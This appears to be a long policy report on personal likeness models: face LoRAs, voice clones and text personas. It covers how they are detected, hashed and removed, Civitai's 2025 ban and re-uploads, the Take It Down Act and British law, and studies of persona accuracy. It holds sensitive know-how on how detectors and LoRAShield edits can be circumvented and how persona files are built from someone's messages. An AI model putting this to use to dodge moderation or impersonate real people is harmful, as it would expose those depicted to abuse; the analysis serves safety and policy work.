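Each v is a direction in the matrix's input, and each u is a direction in its output. The σs are positive numbers, ordered from largest to smallest, that set the strength of each term. If an input lines up closely with v₁, the LoRA adds a lot of u₁ to the output. Some of these matrices take the text of the prompt as input, so their v directions show which words the LoRA responds to.

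The program tries many combinations of words and, without generating any pictures, keeps those that line up best with the two strongest v directions. For each of these prompts, it then generates five pictures with the LoRA and five without it, starting from the same random noise. It discards a prompt if the LoRA's pictures vary more than the base model's. From the rest, it chooses the prompt whose pictures best combine similarity to the other prompts' pictures with difference from the base model's. For a LoRA of Brad Pitt, the winning prompt contained the fragments "brad" and "pitt".

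Qiu and colleagues then checked the pictures against the LoRA's true subject and against one wrong subject. The method was right 98% of the time. Two rival methods were right 94% and 95% of the time, even though the researchers had given those methods the subject to look for.

This is impressive, but the percentages would fit a test of as few as 51 files, with one missed match and one false match. The researchers compared pictures using CLIP, a general image-recognition model, rather than one designed for faces. They tested each file against only one wrong subject, which gives little evidence of whether the method can distinguish people who look alike, such as a singer and her sister. They also used LoRAs for two older families of Stable Diffusion, whereas 69% of the LoRAs that Africa and colleagues surveyed were for versions of Flux.

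To test a voice clone, the investigator would generate speech with it and compare the speaker embedding with one from a genuine recording of the person. A voice converter such as RVC keeps much of the accent and timing of the recording it converts, so the investigator should convert several recordings. These studies of LoRAs did not test voice clones, so their accuracy figures should not be applied to voice clones.

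In some cases nobody may lawfully run the model. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that trying to generate child abuse images is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, whatever the reason and even if the attempt fails. Checking every upload by running it would also be expensive, since Civitai reports hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in one month.

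Their alternative is to feed random noise into the model with the LoRA attached, record the activity in its inner layers, and stop before it produces a picture. A classifier uses these recordings to decide whether someone trained the LoRA on sexual material, but it does not identify any person depicted. Simpler classifiers that used the weights directly sometimes scored higher, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found that they were partly recognizing particular training datasets. A detector for face models could go wrong in the same way, by learning the habits of one prolific uploader.

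### Reading the weights

One can also learn something about a LoRA's subject without running the LoRA. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) proposed training models that take a LoRA's weights as input and predict properties of the private data it was trained on. Africa and colleagues use only u₁, the strongest output direction, from each of a set of layers. They chose u₁ because it describes what the LoRA adds to a picture, which should stay the same if someone changes the trigger word or scales up all the weights.

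The researchers trained 957 LoRAs on seven kinds of harmless subject, such as birds, textures and faces, and tested whether a simple classifier could tell which kind each LoRA was. It scored 0.976 on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random file of the right kind than to a random file of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A classifier that sorted 300 face LoRAs into children, youths and adults scored 0.993. When they hid the age of the faces behind a trigger word and trained the rest of the LoRA on innocent pictures, the score fell to 0.83.

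In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) predicted facial attributes from the weights of LoRAs trained on celebrity photographs, with an average score of 0.90. An investigator could use such a method to narrow down the possibilities, perhaps to a man with grey hair and glasses, but it does not produce a name.

To identify a particular woman from the weights, an investigator would probably need other LoRAs of her, made for the same base model, to compare with the suspect file. Grävinghoff and colleagues worked with a collection of 64,974 LoRAs of 9,256 invented faces, with a median of six per face. They used it to generate and edit LoRAs. It would also suit a test of whether files of the same face can be matched, which they did not run. Testing a detector for facial attributes on this collection would also require putting all the files of one face in either the training set or the test set,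 because otherwise the detector may recognize a face from training instead of detecting the attribute.

Africa and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only harmless stand-ins for abusive LoRAs and that each base model needs its own detector. Adding random noise to the weights made little difference to detection, but two other ways of disguising a LoRA were moderately effective, and the researchers sensibly left out the details.

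### Testing for particular photographs

Membership inference instead estimates whether someone used particular pictures to train a model. The investigator supplies the pictures and gets a probability for each. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*, Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025) tried this on Stable Diffusion after fine-tuning it on 1,120 staff portraits from the Technical University of Denmark.

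They generated 2,500 pictures with that model and another 2,500 with a model fine-tuned on portraits from Aalborg University. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, then tested it on real portraits. It separated the technical university's training portraits from Aalborg's with a score of 0.86. But it scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, at separating the training portraits from others they had held back from the same university. The classifier had learned to recognize the university's portraits but could not tell which ones had been used to train the model.

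Even the 0.86 is slightly inflated. The score was still 0.66 when the pictures came from ordinary Stable Diffusion, which had not trained on the portraits, instead of from the fine-tuned model. A visible logo in the corner of every training portrait raised the score to 1.00, but an almost invisible logo did not help.

These results are for a model trained on more than a thousand portraits, and might be different for a LoRA trained on twenty pictures of one woman. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) would be closer to what she wants to know, because it tests whether a person was in the training data, whichever pictures the maker used. Makers may also be able to resist such tests. *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation Against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, by Luo, Xu and colleagues, proposes a way of training LoRAs that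 protects against them, because training pictures may be private.

If the legal test is whether the file can produce a woman's likeness, she would not have to prove which photographs its maker used. She would need that proof mainly against someone who says he trained the model on a look-alike.

### File fingerprints

Hosts and police already have a reliable way to recognize a file they have seen before. A hash function turns a file into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and with a modern hash function, the chance that two different files share one is too small to matter. A host can use a list of fingerprints to block exact copies of a LoRA it has removed, and the police can check a seized disk against the same list without running any of the models on it.

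A retrained LoRA has a different fingerprint because training is partly random. The program usually starts by filling A with random numbers, then shuffles the photographs and adds random noise to them during training. Two LoRAs trained on the same twenty photographs may draw the same woman equally well but have almost no numbers in common.

The numbers can differ even without retraining. Han and colleagues point out that infinitely many pairs of B and A have the same product, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Files containing these different pairs produce the same pictures but have different fingerprints. Han and colleagues convert each pair to a standard form, based on the same u, v and σ terms as above. A host could recognize these files as equivalent by comparing their standard forms, allowing for rounding. It still would not recognize a retrained LoRA, because the product is different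 too.

### Most alarms can be false

Even when a detector is accurate, about half of the files it flags can turn out not to be personal models. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 files, of which 20,000 are personal models, and its detector catches 95% of the personal models and wrongly flags 2% of the other files. It would flag 19,000 files correctly and 19,600 wrongly. These figures are invented, but the error rates are not far from those in the published tests.

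Correct flags: 95% of 20,000 = 19,000

Wrong flags: 2% of 980,000 = 19,600

The detector flags 38,600 files, and slightly more than half of those flags are wrong. It also misses 1,000 models of particular people. Deleting every flagged file would remove 19,600 files that have nothing to do with any particular person. Having a moderator spend one minute on each flag would instead take about 640 hours, which is manageable for a large company but not for a volunteer site.

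The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common personal models are. If they made up 15.27% of files, as in the Civitai survey, about nine in ten flags would be correct. Qiu and colleagues tested equal numbers of right and wrong matches, which makes any detector look better than it would on a platform where most files depict nobody in particular.

Searching for one woman is harder still. Suppose five of the million files depict her, and a face-matching program wrongly matches one file in a thousand. She would get about 1,000 wrong files along with her five. The program could still save her a lot of work, but a match is not proof that a file depicts her, and even a correct match may be a file she agreed to.

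### Editing a LoRA to limit misuse

A host that finds a lawful face model may want to keep it available and stop people from making nudes with it. LoRAShield, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, edits a LoRA for this purpose. The owner names something the LoRA should not draw, and the program changes the LoRA's weights to reduce the sum

difference between the response to the blocked word and the response to a harmless one + η × size of the change to the LoRA,

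where η sets how much the program should avoid disturbing everything else. A language model supplies similar words, so that a user cannot get around the edit with a synonym.

Editing one LoRA takes about 14 seconds, so one graphics chip could process 100,000 of them in about 16 days. In tests with three base models, editing lowered an automatic nudity detector's scores from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. When Chen and colleagues added a second LoRA for altering people's clothes, the edited LoRA scored 0.08, compared with 0.70 for the unedited version.

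However, the nudity tests used LoRAs for two art styles. The researchers also tested two portrait LoRAs, one of Donald Trump and one of a cat, but reported no nudity scores for them, so the evidence for face models is limited. LoRAShield also does not identify whom a LoRA depicts, and the owner must specify what to block. This works for a woman who shares a model of herself, but a stranger who trained a model of her to make pornography has no reason to ask for the edit.

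Chen and colleagues admit that a determined person could use the edited LoRA to generate ordinary pictures of its subject and train a new LoRA on them.

### Evidence on a private device

Hosts can inspect every file that users upload, but the police need legal authority to search a private computer. The US Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant even to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The warrant has to describe what they are looking for. Officers looking for evidence of fraud may come across a file called "Test model", but they usually cannot seize it as evidence of another crime unless its criminal nature is obvious, which is rarely the case with a LoRA. A possession offence would make such files easier to seize, because the police could seek a warrant for the model itself.

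Encryption can defeat a lawful search. British police can require a suspect to hand over a password or key, usually with a judge's permission. Refusing is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, or five if the case involves national security or child abuse images. American courts disagree about whether such orders violate the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself. The highest courts of Massachusetts and New Jersey have allowed them, while those of Pennsylvania and Indiana have refused them. If a voice profile is on a company's server, investigators can ask the company for it and may not need the suspect's password.

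Finding suspicious pictures does not prove that their owner has a model. The pictures may not be deepfakes, and people are often wrong about this. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) cites a review of 56 studies in which people's overall accuracy at detecting deepfakes was only 55.54%. The pictures may also have come from someone else, or from an online service that keeps no model of the person. But some popular image programs save the prompt and the names of any LoRAs inside each picture they make, and a few also save a fingerprint of the LoRA. If the fingerprint matches a file on the same disk, investigators can link the picture to that file without comparing faces.

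Prosecutors also have to prove that the suspect knew what he had. The best evidence is probably a folder of captioned photographs of the woman stored with the training program's log, which together show whom he meant to model and when. A search for her name on a hosting platform, or a saved prompt that includes the trigger word, would also help. If the disk holds only an unlabelled file that he never opened, an expert can run it and establish that it produces images of her, but this will not prove that he knew.

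## Removal by hosting platforms, and where the models went

Hosting platforms were deleting models of real people before any law clearly required them to. The best-documented case is Civitai, which banned all models of real people in May 2025, whether or not the person was famous or the model was sexual. Because the ban was sudden and covered everyone at once, it is the nearest thing to an experiment on what happens when such models lose their main host.

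### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month by November 2024. It originally allowed models of real people on certain conditions. Ghosh and colleagues describe a notice on bounties asking for a real person's likeness. Under the notice, users could make only non-sexual pictures for non-commercial use, and the person depicted or their legal representative could ask Civitai to remove the bounty.

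This left it to the person depicted to find the page and complain. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on only 14 of the 24 explicit requests for real people (58%), where it was most needed, compared with 86% of the non-explicit ones.

In December 2023, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The filter applied to Civitai's own image generator, so people who downloaded a face model could still use any prompt on their own computers. In August 2024, the site banned all bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found some still on the site when they wrote their paper, published in January 2026.

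Payment companies had more effect. In spring 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for "Buzz", the site's currency, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

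Civitai announced the ban on 22 May, while it was looking for a replacement payment provider. Its *Policy Update* (2025) told users that the company had to finish the removals that week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". The update also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images that President Trump had signed three days earlier.

The payment companies had power over the site but not much over the people making the models, who had little income to lose. Bounties in Ghosh and colleagues' sample paid an average of five or six dollars each, and recorded payments for bounties of every kind totaled about $27,000 over more than 15 months.

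### What the ban covered, and Civitai in late 2026

Civitai's ban applied to any model or image based on a real person, including a private individual, even if the image was innocent. It also covered film characters who looked like their actors, and Civitai gave Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones as an example. The announcement made no exception for satire or for people who had trained a model on their own face.

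Civitai uploaders were supposed to have a short time to save their files. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, a 404 Media article, describes a Telegram channel where people who made fake pornography urged one another to download as many models as they could. Some complained that the models were already gone, and the reporter's searches of the site supported this. Civitai eventually deleted at least 50,000 models.

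Civitai's announcement did not explain how moderators would recognize private people, so the ban probably worked better for celebrities.

Civitai's ban on likeness models still seems to be in force. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's weekly updates, records no change to the ban in October or November 2026. It also doesn't mention the launch of the consent checks that Civitai said in 2025 it was developing with other companies, which might have allowed some likeness models to return. Civitai now runs two sites, civitai.com and civitai.red, and limits mature content more strictly on civitai.com. Users of both sites had to accept new terms in October, but the changes Civitai announced concerned violence and sexual content involving minors.

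Two changes that Civitai made in October could affect how well it enforces the ban. The site now refuses to publish a file that is already live on another creator's page, and it unpublishes copies that its scans find. Civitai introduced this check to stop people from copying one another's models, but it could use the same method to block known models of real people. It also stopped checking the captions on training pictures and now checks only the trigger word, which often does not indicate whom a model depicts.

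In November, Civitai started a service for hiring creators to do custom work, such as training a LoRA. Commissions for models of real people would break the site's rules, but bounties that broke the rules stayed up after August 2024.

There seems to be no good count of the personal models still on the site. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2026 search for seven terms often associated with abusive models, such as "teen" and "undress", which found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. But another of the terms was "realistic", so many of these models may have nothing to do with any real person, as the researchers acknowledge.

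### Re-uploads to Hugging Face

Civitai users began an organized effort to save the models in May 2025, and by July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. 404 Media found a Discord channel with hundreds of members working on this, some sharing software for copying models from Civitai in batches. Because the re-uploaded files had generic names, people couldn't find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity and used a separate index instead.

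Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, helped the reporter find the files. They had a list of the models that Civitai had deleted, with each file's name, old address and fingerprint. The re-uploaded files were exact copies with the same fingerprints, so Hugging Face could have used the list to find and remove them.

The re-uploads amount to about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. That figure covers copies on only one host, so some of the other nine-tenths may still exist on other sites or on people's own disks. The re-uploaders may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case a tenth of the models could account for much more than a tenth of the use.

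Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the files were still there. Transformer also found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornography of female celebrities. One, for making sexual pictures of a teenage-looking version of an actress, had been on the site for almost five months. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report any they knew of.

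Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses. By 24 July, the company had removed some of the models but left others up, including a video model of the same actress with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. It had not banned the few accounts that had uploaded most of the files.

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, so the models designed for pornography clearly broke its rules. Its rules on ordinary face models were less clear. 404 Media found no explicit rule against models of real people, although Hawkins and colleagues had cited a general requirement that anyone represented in content must consent. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might reasonably want those for satire.

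More recent criticism of Hugging Face is mostly about other tools. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site and found that seven would make fake nudes without any attempt to bypass safeguards, according to *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (OECD, 2026), an AI-written summary. The description attached to *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) extends this finding to a majority of all Hugging Face's models, which a test of nine tools cannot establish. These tools edit whatever photograph the user supplies, so the test is evidence about the company's moderation but not about what happened to the files from Civitai.

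### Activity on 4chan after the ban

Medeiros and colleagues found that a 4chan thread's mentions of LoRAs, base models, file-sharing services and similar resources spiked briefly in July and August 2025. They suggest that some of the sharing may have moved there from Civitai. In a July comment that supports this, a user downloading a LoRA of one celebrity wrote that people had been forced to make new ones privately since Civitai's ban. The same user could not find LoRAs of two other celebrities.

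The spike is weak evidence. The researchers' data start on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they don't cover activity before it. June also has only 22 days of data, so its total would be lower than July's even if people had posted at the same rate throughout. Someone who mentions a LoRA may also be asking for one or complaining about one rather than sharing it.

Any of several other events at about the same time could have sent people to 4chan. MrDeepFakes, a major website for sexual deepfakes, closed on 4 May. Many Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, another hosting platform, but in July it "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Later that month, Civitai blocked visitors from Britain because of the country's online safety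 law.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence about what happened to the files. The researchers studied a different 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026 and collected 4,216 working links to models from its threads and from guides that users had shared there. Publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and 864 of those, or about 60%, were LoRAs of a particular person. Almost all of the 864 depicted female celebrities.

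Users shared 98.7% of the sexual models through a single archive of files that other sites had removed. Nearly all the models there had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, but people could still download them through other links.

So deleting a model from its original host often fails to make it unavailable. But the 63% figure does not show what share of deleted models survive, because Cui and colleagues counted only working links. Their sample would look the same even if most deleted models had vanished completely. The 98.7% figure describes how people on one board shared links, not the archive's share of use, and some of those links came from guides that may have listed many models from the same place.

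Neither study shows how total use changed, because they covered different boards in different months and neither counted how many pictures people made with each model. The ban did not affect copies people had already downloaded, so if it reduced use, it must have done so mainly among people who did not yet have the files.

### Did the models only move?

For committed users, the ban plausibly just moved the models elsewhere. People on 4chan link to the same guides each time they start a new thread. An experienced user can probably still get the same model file of a famous actress with a few extra steps.

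Kamachee and colleagues argue that making abuse less convenient reduces it, even when determined people can get around the obstacle. They reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards are pointless once harmful tools are available somewhere. Part of their evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI trained on data filtered to remove adult content. Civitai had 186 variants of it tagged as sexual, compared with 37,075 for the first version and 19,015 for SDXL, a later one. People could have fine-tuned version 2 to restore its ability to produce adult content, but few did.

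This is good evidence that people avoid extra work, but it does not establish that they made fewer sexual pictures. They could keep using the first version, and comments that Kamachee and colleagues quote suggest that many abandoned version 2 for this reason. Inconvenience is much more likely to reduce use when people have no equally easy alternative.

After May 2025, there may have been no easy substitute for Civitai as a source of celebrity face models. Before then, a curious person could type an actress's name into the site, look at sample pictures and download the model. Now that person has to find a forum, follow a guide and look up a file with an uninformative name. Most requests for help on 4chan go unanswered, although there is no figure from before the ban to compare this with.

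Medeiros and colleagues also studied Reddit, where people advertised nudification apps in return for free credits. In October 2025, one popular app changed its terms to let it end rewards and cancel users' credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most later posts about it were complaints. Some users switched to other apps, but the drop shows that much of the promotion depended on a small reward.

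The ban probably reduced casual use, although nobody has measured by how much. Its effect on the total number of fake pictures could still be small, because a few people request or make a large share of them. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake bounties in Ghosh and colleagues' sample, and one person on the board that Cui and colleagues studied had produced 780 pictures and videos.

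The ban was also unlikely to help people who are not famous much, because Civitai probably had few models of them to delete. About 56% of the sexual fakes that Cui and colleagues found depicted such people.

### Voice models and the music industry

There is no comparable study of voice models. Hosts have removed some of them, but not consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed several models that made the Chinese president sing, but kept similar ones of President Biden. A Hugging Face founder who removed one of the Xi models said that the underlying software did not allow political uses and that Hugging Face did not allow people to impersonate someone without consent. Both reasons seem to apply to the Biden models too.

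Record companies have more money and lawyers than most people whose voices are cloned, but their main legal tool is copyright, which does not protect the sound of a voice. In 2023, Universal Music had a song with imitations of Drake and The Weeknd removed from streaming services, but anyone with the voice models could still make another.

The music industry has also acted against people who share the models. In 2023 the Recording Industry Association of America obtained a subpoena to make Discord identify users of a large voice-cloning community, alleging that people there were sharing copyrighted recordings. Its British counterpart, the BPI, threatened in 2024 to sue Jammable, a website that offered thousands of voice models, including many of famous singers.

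A copyright complaint about songs can get a collection of training recordings taken down, and perhaps a whole community. It is less certain to work against a voice model, because a court would have to accept that the model itself infringes the copyright in the recordings. An ordinary person has an even weaker claim if someone else recorded her voice, since she may own no copyright in the recording. Tennessee's ELVIS Act avoids the copyright question by applying directly to tools that imitate a person's voice.

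### What the Take It Down Act and British law require

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

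The Act covers images but almost certainly not models. It applies to a "visual depiction" of nudity or sexual conduct, and its definition of that term, borrowed from the federal law on child abuse images, does not easily fit a LoRA. An ordinary face model would be even further outside the Act, because the file need not contain anything sexual. The Act does not cover voice clones.

If a model's page on Civitai or Hugging Face included an explicit sample picture of a real woman, she could have the picture removed within 48 hours, but the host could leave the model up. Civitai cited the Act when it announced its ban, but the ban went well beyond what the Act required.

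The subscription site Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026) is one example of how platforms comply. Fanvue promises to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. It also promises to take reasonable steps to remove "substantially similar copies" and prevent re-uploads, which goes further than the Act's rule on identical copies. A similar promise about model files would have helped the women affected by the Hugging Face re-uploads.

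Medeiros and colleagues found that users of the 4chan thread knew about this gap. Even so, the law seems to have made some people more cautious. According to one commenter, a well-known maker of LoRAs shared them only by torrent, a way of passing files directly between users, because he was American. Others moved to private messaging groups, which they believed the law did not cover. This may make the files harder for newcomers to find, but it also hides them from the police and researchers to some extent.

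Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires any company whose service lets users share content to assess the risk that people will use the service for illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content quickly once the company knows about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The Act defines content to include "data of any description", which is broad enough to cover a model file. But the file must also be illegal content, which generally means that having or sharing it is an offence. Since June 2026, supplying a tool for making fake intimate images of adults has been an offence under section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act. A LoRA openly designed to make pornography of a real actress is therefore probably illegal content. A host that knew about it would have to remove it, even if the actress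 had never complained.

An ordinary face model of the same actress would not be illegal content merely because it depicts her, and neither would a voice clone, unless someone supplies it for fraud or another crime. British law therefore covers some files that the Take It Down Act misses, but far fewer than Civitai's own ban does.

### Notice, screening and payment pressure compared

Hosts can wait for complaints, check files when users upload them, or change their rules because payment companies insist. Each method leads to different mistakes and burdens different people.

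| | Removal on notice | Screening at upload | Payment pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow unless the law sets a deadline | Can stop a file before anyone downloads it | Fast once a site's income is at risk |
| Main errors | Misses files that nobody reports | Misses retrained models and wrongly flags others | Removes satire and models made with consent |
| Who bears most of the cost | The person depicted | The host, and uploaders it wrongly refuses | The host and lawful users |

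Removal on notice is in principle the most precise method, because the person depicted can say whether she agreed. But she may not know that a model exists, especially if it is called "Test model". Journalists did much of the work of finding such models on Hugging Face, but the company removed only some of the files on their list.

Screening is better at preventing copies from spreading, and Cui and colleagues recommend that hosts concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. But fingerprints catch only exact copies, and a detector for new personal models could raise so many false alarms that a host would need to pay moderators to check them. The host would also need to offer a way to appeal. In October 2026, Civitai introduced a new appeals form that lets the owner of a removed model challenge the decision.

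Payment pressure was the most powerful of the three in Civitai's case. Legislators took years to pass laws on deepfakes, whereas Civitai promised to remove all its models of real people within a week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that this would significantly hamper the makers of fake pornography, "at least temporarily". But a payment company wants to avoid risk to its business and has no particular reason to distinguish a fake nude from a parody of a president. People who lost lawful models could not appeal to the payment companies. Payment pressure also has little effect on an archive or forum that does not depend on card payments.

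The most practical improvement would be for hosts to share fingerprints of the models they remove. One valid complaint could then block exact copies on every participating site, and the woman depicted would not have to find each copy herself. The shared list should record why a host removed each file, because Civitai deleted harmless models along with abusive ones, and other hosts may have good reason to keep the harmless ones.

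## Models that imitate how a person writes and talks

A host can recognize an exact copy of a face model by the file's fingerprint. Fingerprints are much less useful against a persona model, because the part about the person may be a few pages of ordinary text that anyone can reword. It is also hard to say what a ban on possessing a persona model would prohibit.

### Three ways to build a persona

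A man who still has messages from a woman he used to work with could use them to make a chatbot that writes like her. He could fine-tune a LoRA on the messages, or use retrieval, which gives an unmodified language model the messages most relevant to each question. Jia and Sharma (2026) built personas from people's answers to a Dutch survey panel and found that retrieval gave the clearest gains (*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*).

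The simplest way to imitate how a person writes and talks is to give a general chatbot a written description of her. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program that writes the description from chat logs, emails, documents or screenshots. The program produces one document about how she works, such as what she checks first when reviewing code, and another about how she talks and deals with people. It then combines them into a text file, called a skill, that AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex can load. If the agent imitates her inaccurately, the user types something like "she would push back here" and the program adds a correction.

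By late May 2026, the program's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that the project went viral in China among young workers worried about their jobs and also offered to distil Steve Jobs and the Buddha. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill faithfully models anyone, and they had not yet tested how well the skills work.

### How closely personas match people

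In the best-known test, which began in 2024, an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated all three two weeks later. The researchers put each person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

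The study became known for a figure of 85% on the General Social Survey. The researchers got this figure by dividing the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency, because people do not always give the same answer two weeks later. They have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and report the raw percentages.

| What the prediction used | Survey answers matched |
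|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview-based model's score of 69.4 is 87% of the person's own consistency score of 79.5. This ratio overstates how closely the model matches the person, because always picking the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. The interview is still a real improvement, closing about half of the gap between that crude guess and the person's own consistency, and adding the survey answers brings that to about two thirds.

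The model finds some answers in the transcript and infers others. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. The facts seem to matter much more than the phrasing, since the bullet-point summary removed the person's own language and lost less than one percentage point.

The results for economic games were much worse. With both the interview and the survey answers, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.28 from guessing the group's average for everybody. The model had learned what people say about themselves, but this did not help it predict how they would share money. After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of this kind.

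*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model's answers with the same person's in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.20. On an accuracy score that gives partial credit for near misses, these detailed personas scored 0.748, personas with only demographic details scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

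The two teams measured different things. Peng and colleagues tested, one question at a time, whether the model could predict who would answer high and who would answer low. A model can do well across a whole survey by predicting the popular answers and still fail that test. Park and colleagues later ran some of the Peng team's checks on their own data. When given the interview and survey answers, the model agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. When given only demographic details, it agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person. So a detailed persona can capture something individual, at least on survey questions much like those whose answers it was given.

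Other tests from 2026 mostly support the cautious view. Jia and Sharma found that personas did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on subjective questions and unusual answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models predict personality from people's own writing, which is closer to what a stalker or a fan would have. Many of the models made predictions near the population average, which can keep the average error low without showing how any one person differs from others. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

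None of these tests measured whether a friend would mistake the persona's messages for the real person's. An impersonator might fool a friend with a few of the person's habits of phrasing and some private facts, even if the persona got all the person's political opinions wrong.

### When the model is a page of text

Suppose the police find a document on the man's laptop in which he wrote that his former colleague answers criticism with a question, hates phone calls and signs off with her initials. It might be a handover note, a draft performance review or research for a novel. Whatever his reason for writing it, it would work as a persona if he gave it to a chatbot.

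A suitable test for face models is whether the file produces a likeness once someone loads it into a compatible base model. The same test would cover almost any long text about a person, because an ordinary chatbot can use the text directly. Each of the 1,052 interview transcripts would count, and so might a published memoir. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds its personas from archived public interviews, so many of the interviews on a newspaper's website could count too.

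A law limited to trained weights would leave out everything COLLEAGUE.SKILL produces, and the weights it did cover might not have been trained on the person being imitated. Park and colleagues got their best survey result, 75.2%, from a model with a LoRA trained on *other* participants. The information about the person being imitated was still text in the prompt.

A legislature could instead cover text that someone prepared for use as a persona. A skill file's standard header, which contains instructions for an agent to load the file, would be good evidence of that purpose. But the owner could delete the header in a few seconds and paste the rest into a chatbot.

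### What people have done with personas

In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant, launched a feature called Expert Review. Paying customers could upload a draft and receive comments attributed to well-known writers, including the novelist Stephen King and the journalist Julia Angwin. Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in March 2026. According to the complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), the company had not asked any of these writers for permission, and the advice under Angwin's name included "Sharpen the opening".

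This is a case of false endorsement, and it hardly matters whether the imitation was good. Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* calls some of the advice bland and asks why anyone would attribute it to a famous reporter. The obvious reason is that the name helps to sell it. Angwin objects that she might disagree with the advice and that customers could blame her if it served them badly. Grammarly has withdrawn the feature, which also imitated dead academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

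Impersonation is worse when the chatbot claims to be the real person. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's services had hosted flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, Anne Hathaway and other celebrities without their permission, some of which told users they were the actual stars. A Meta employee had made several of the chatbots.

Personas can also put private people in danger. James Florence, a Massachusetts man, set up chatbots to pose as a university professor he was harassing. He gave them her home address and had them invite strangers to visit. The chatbots did not need to reproduce her opinions or writing style to do this. Florence agreed in 2025 to plead guilty to cyberstalking.

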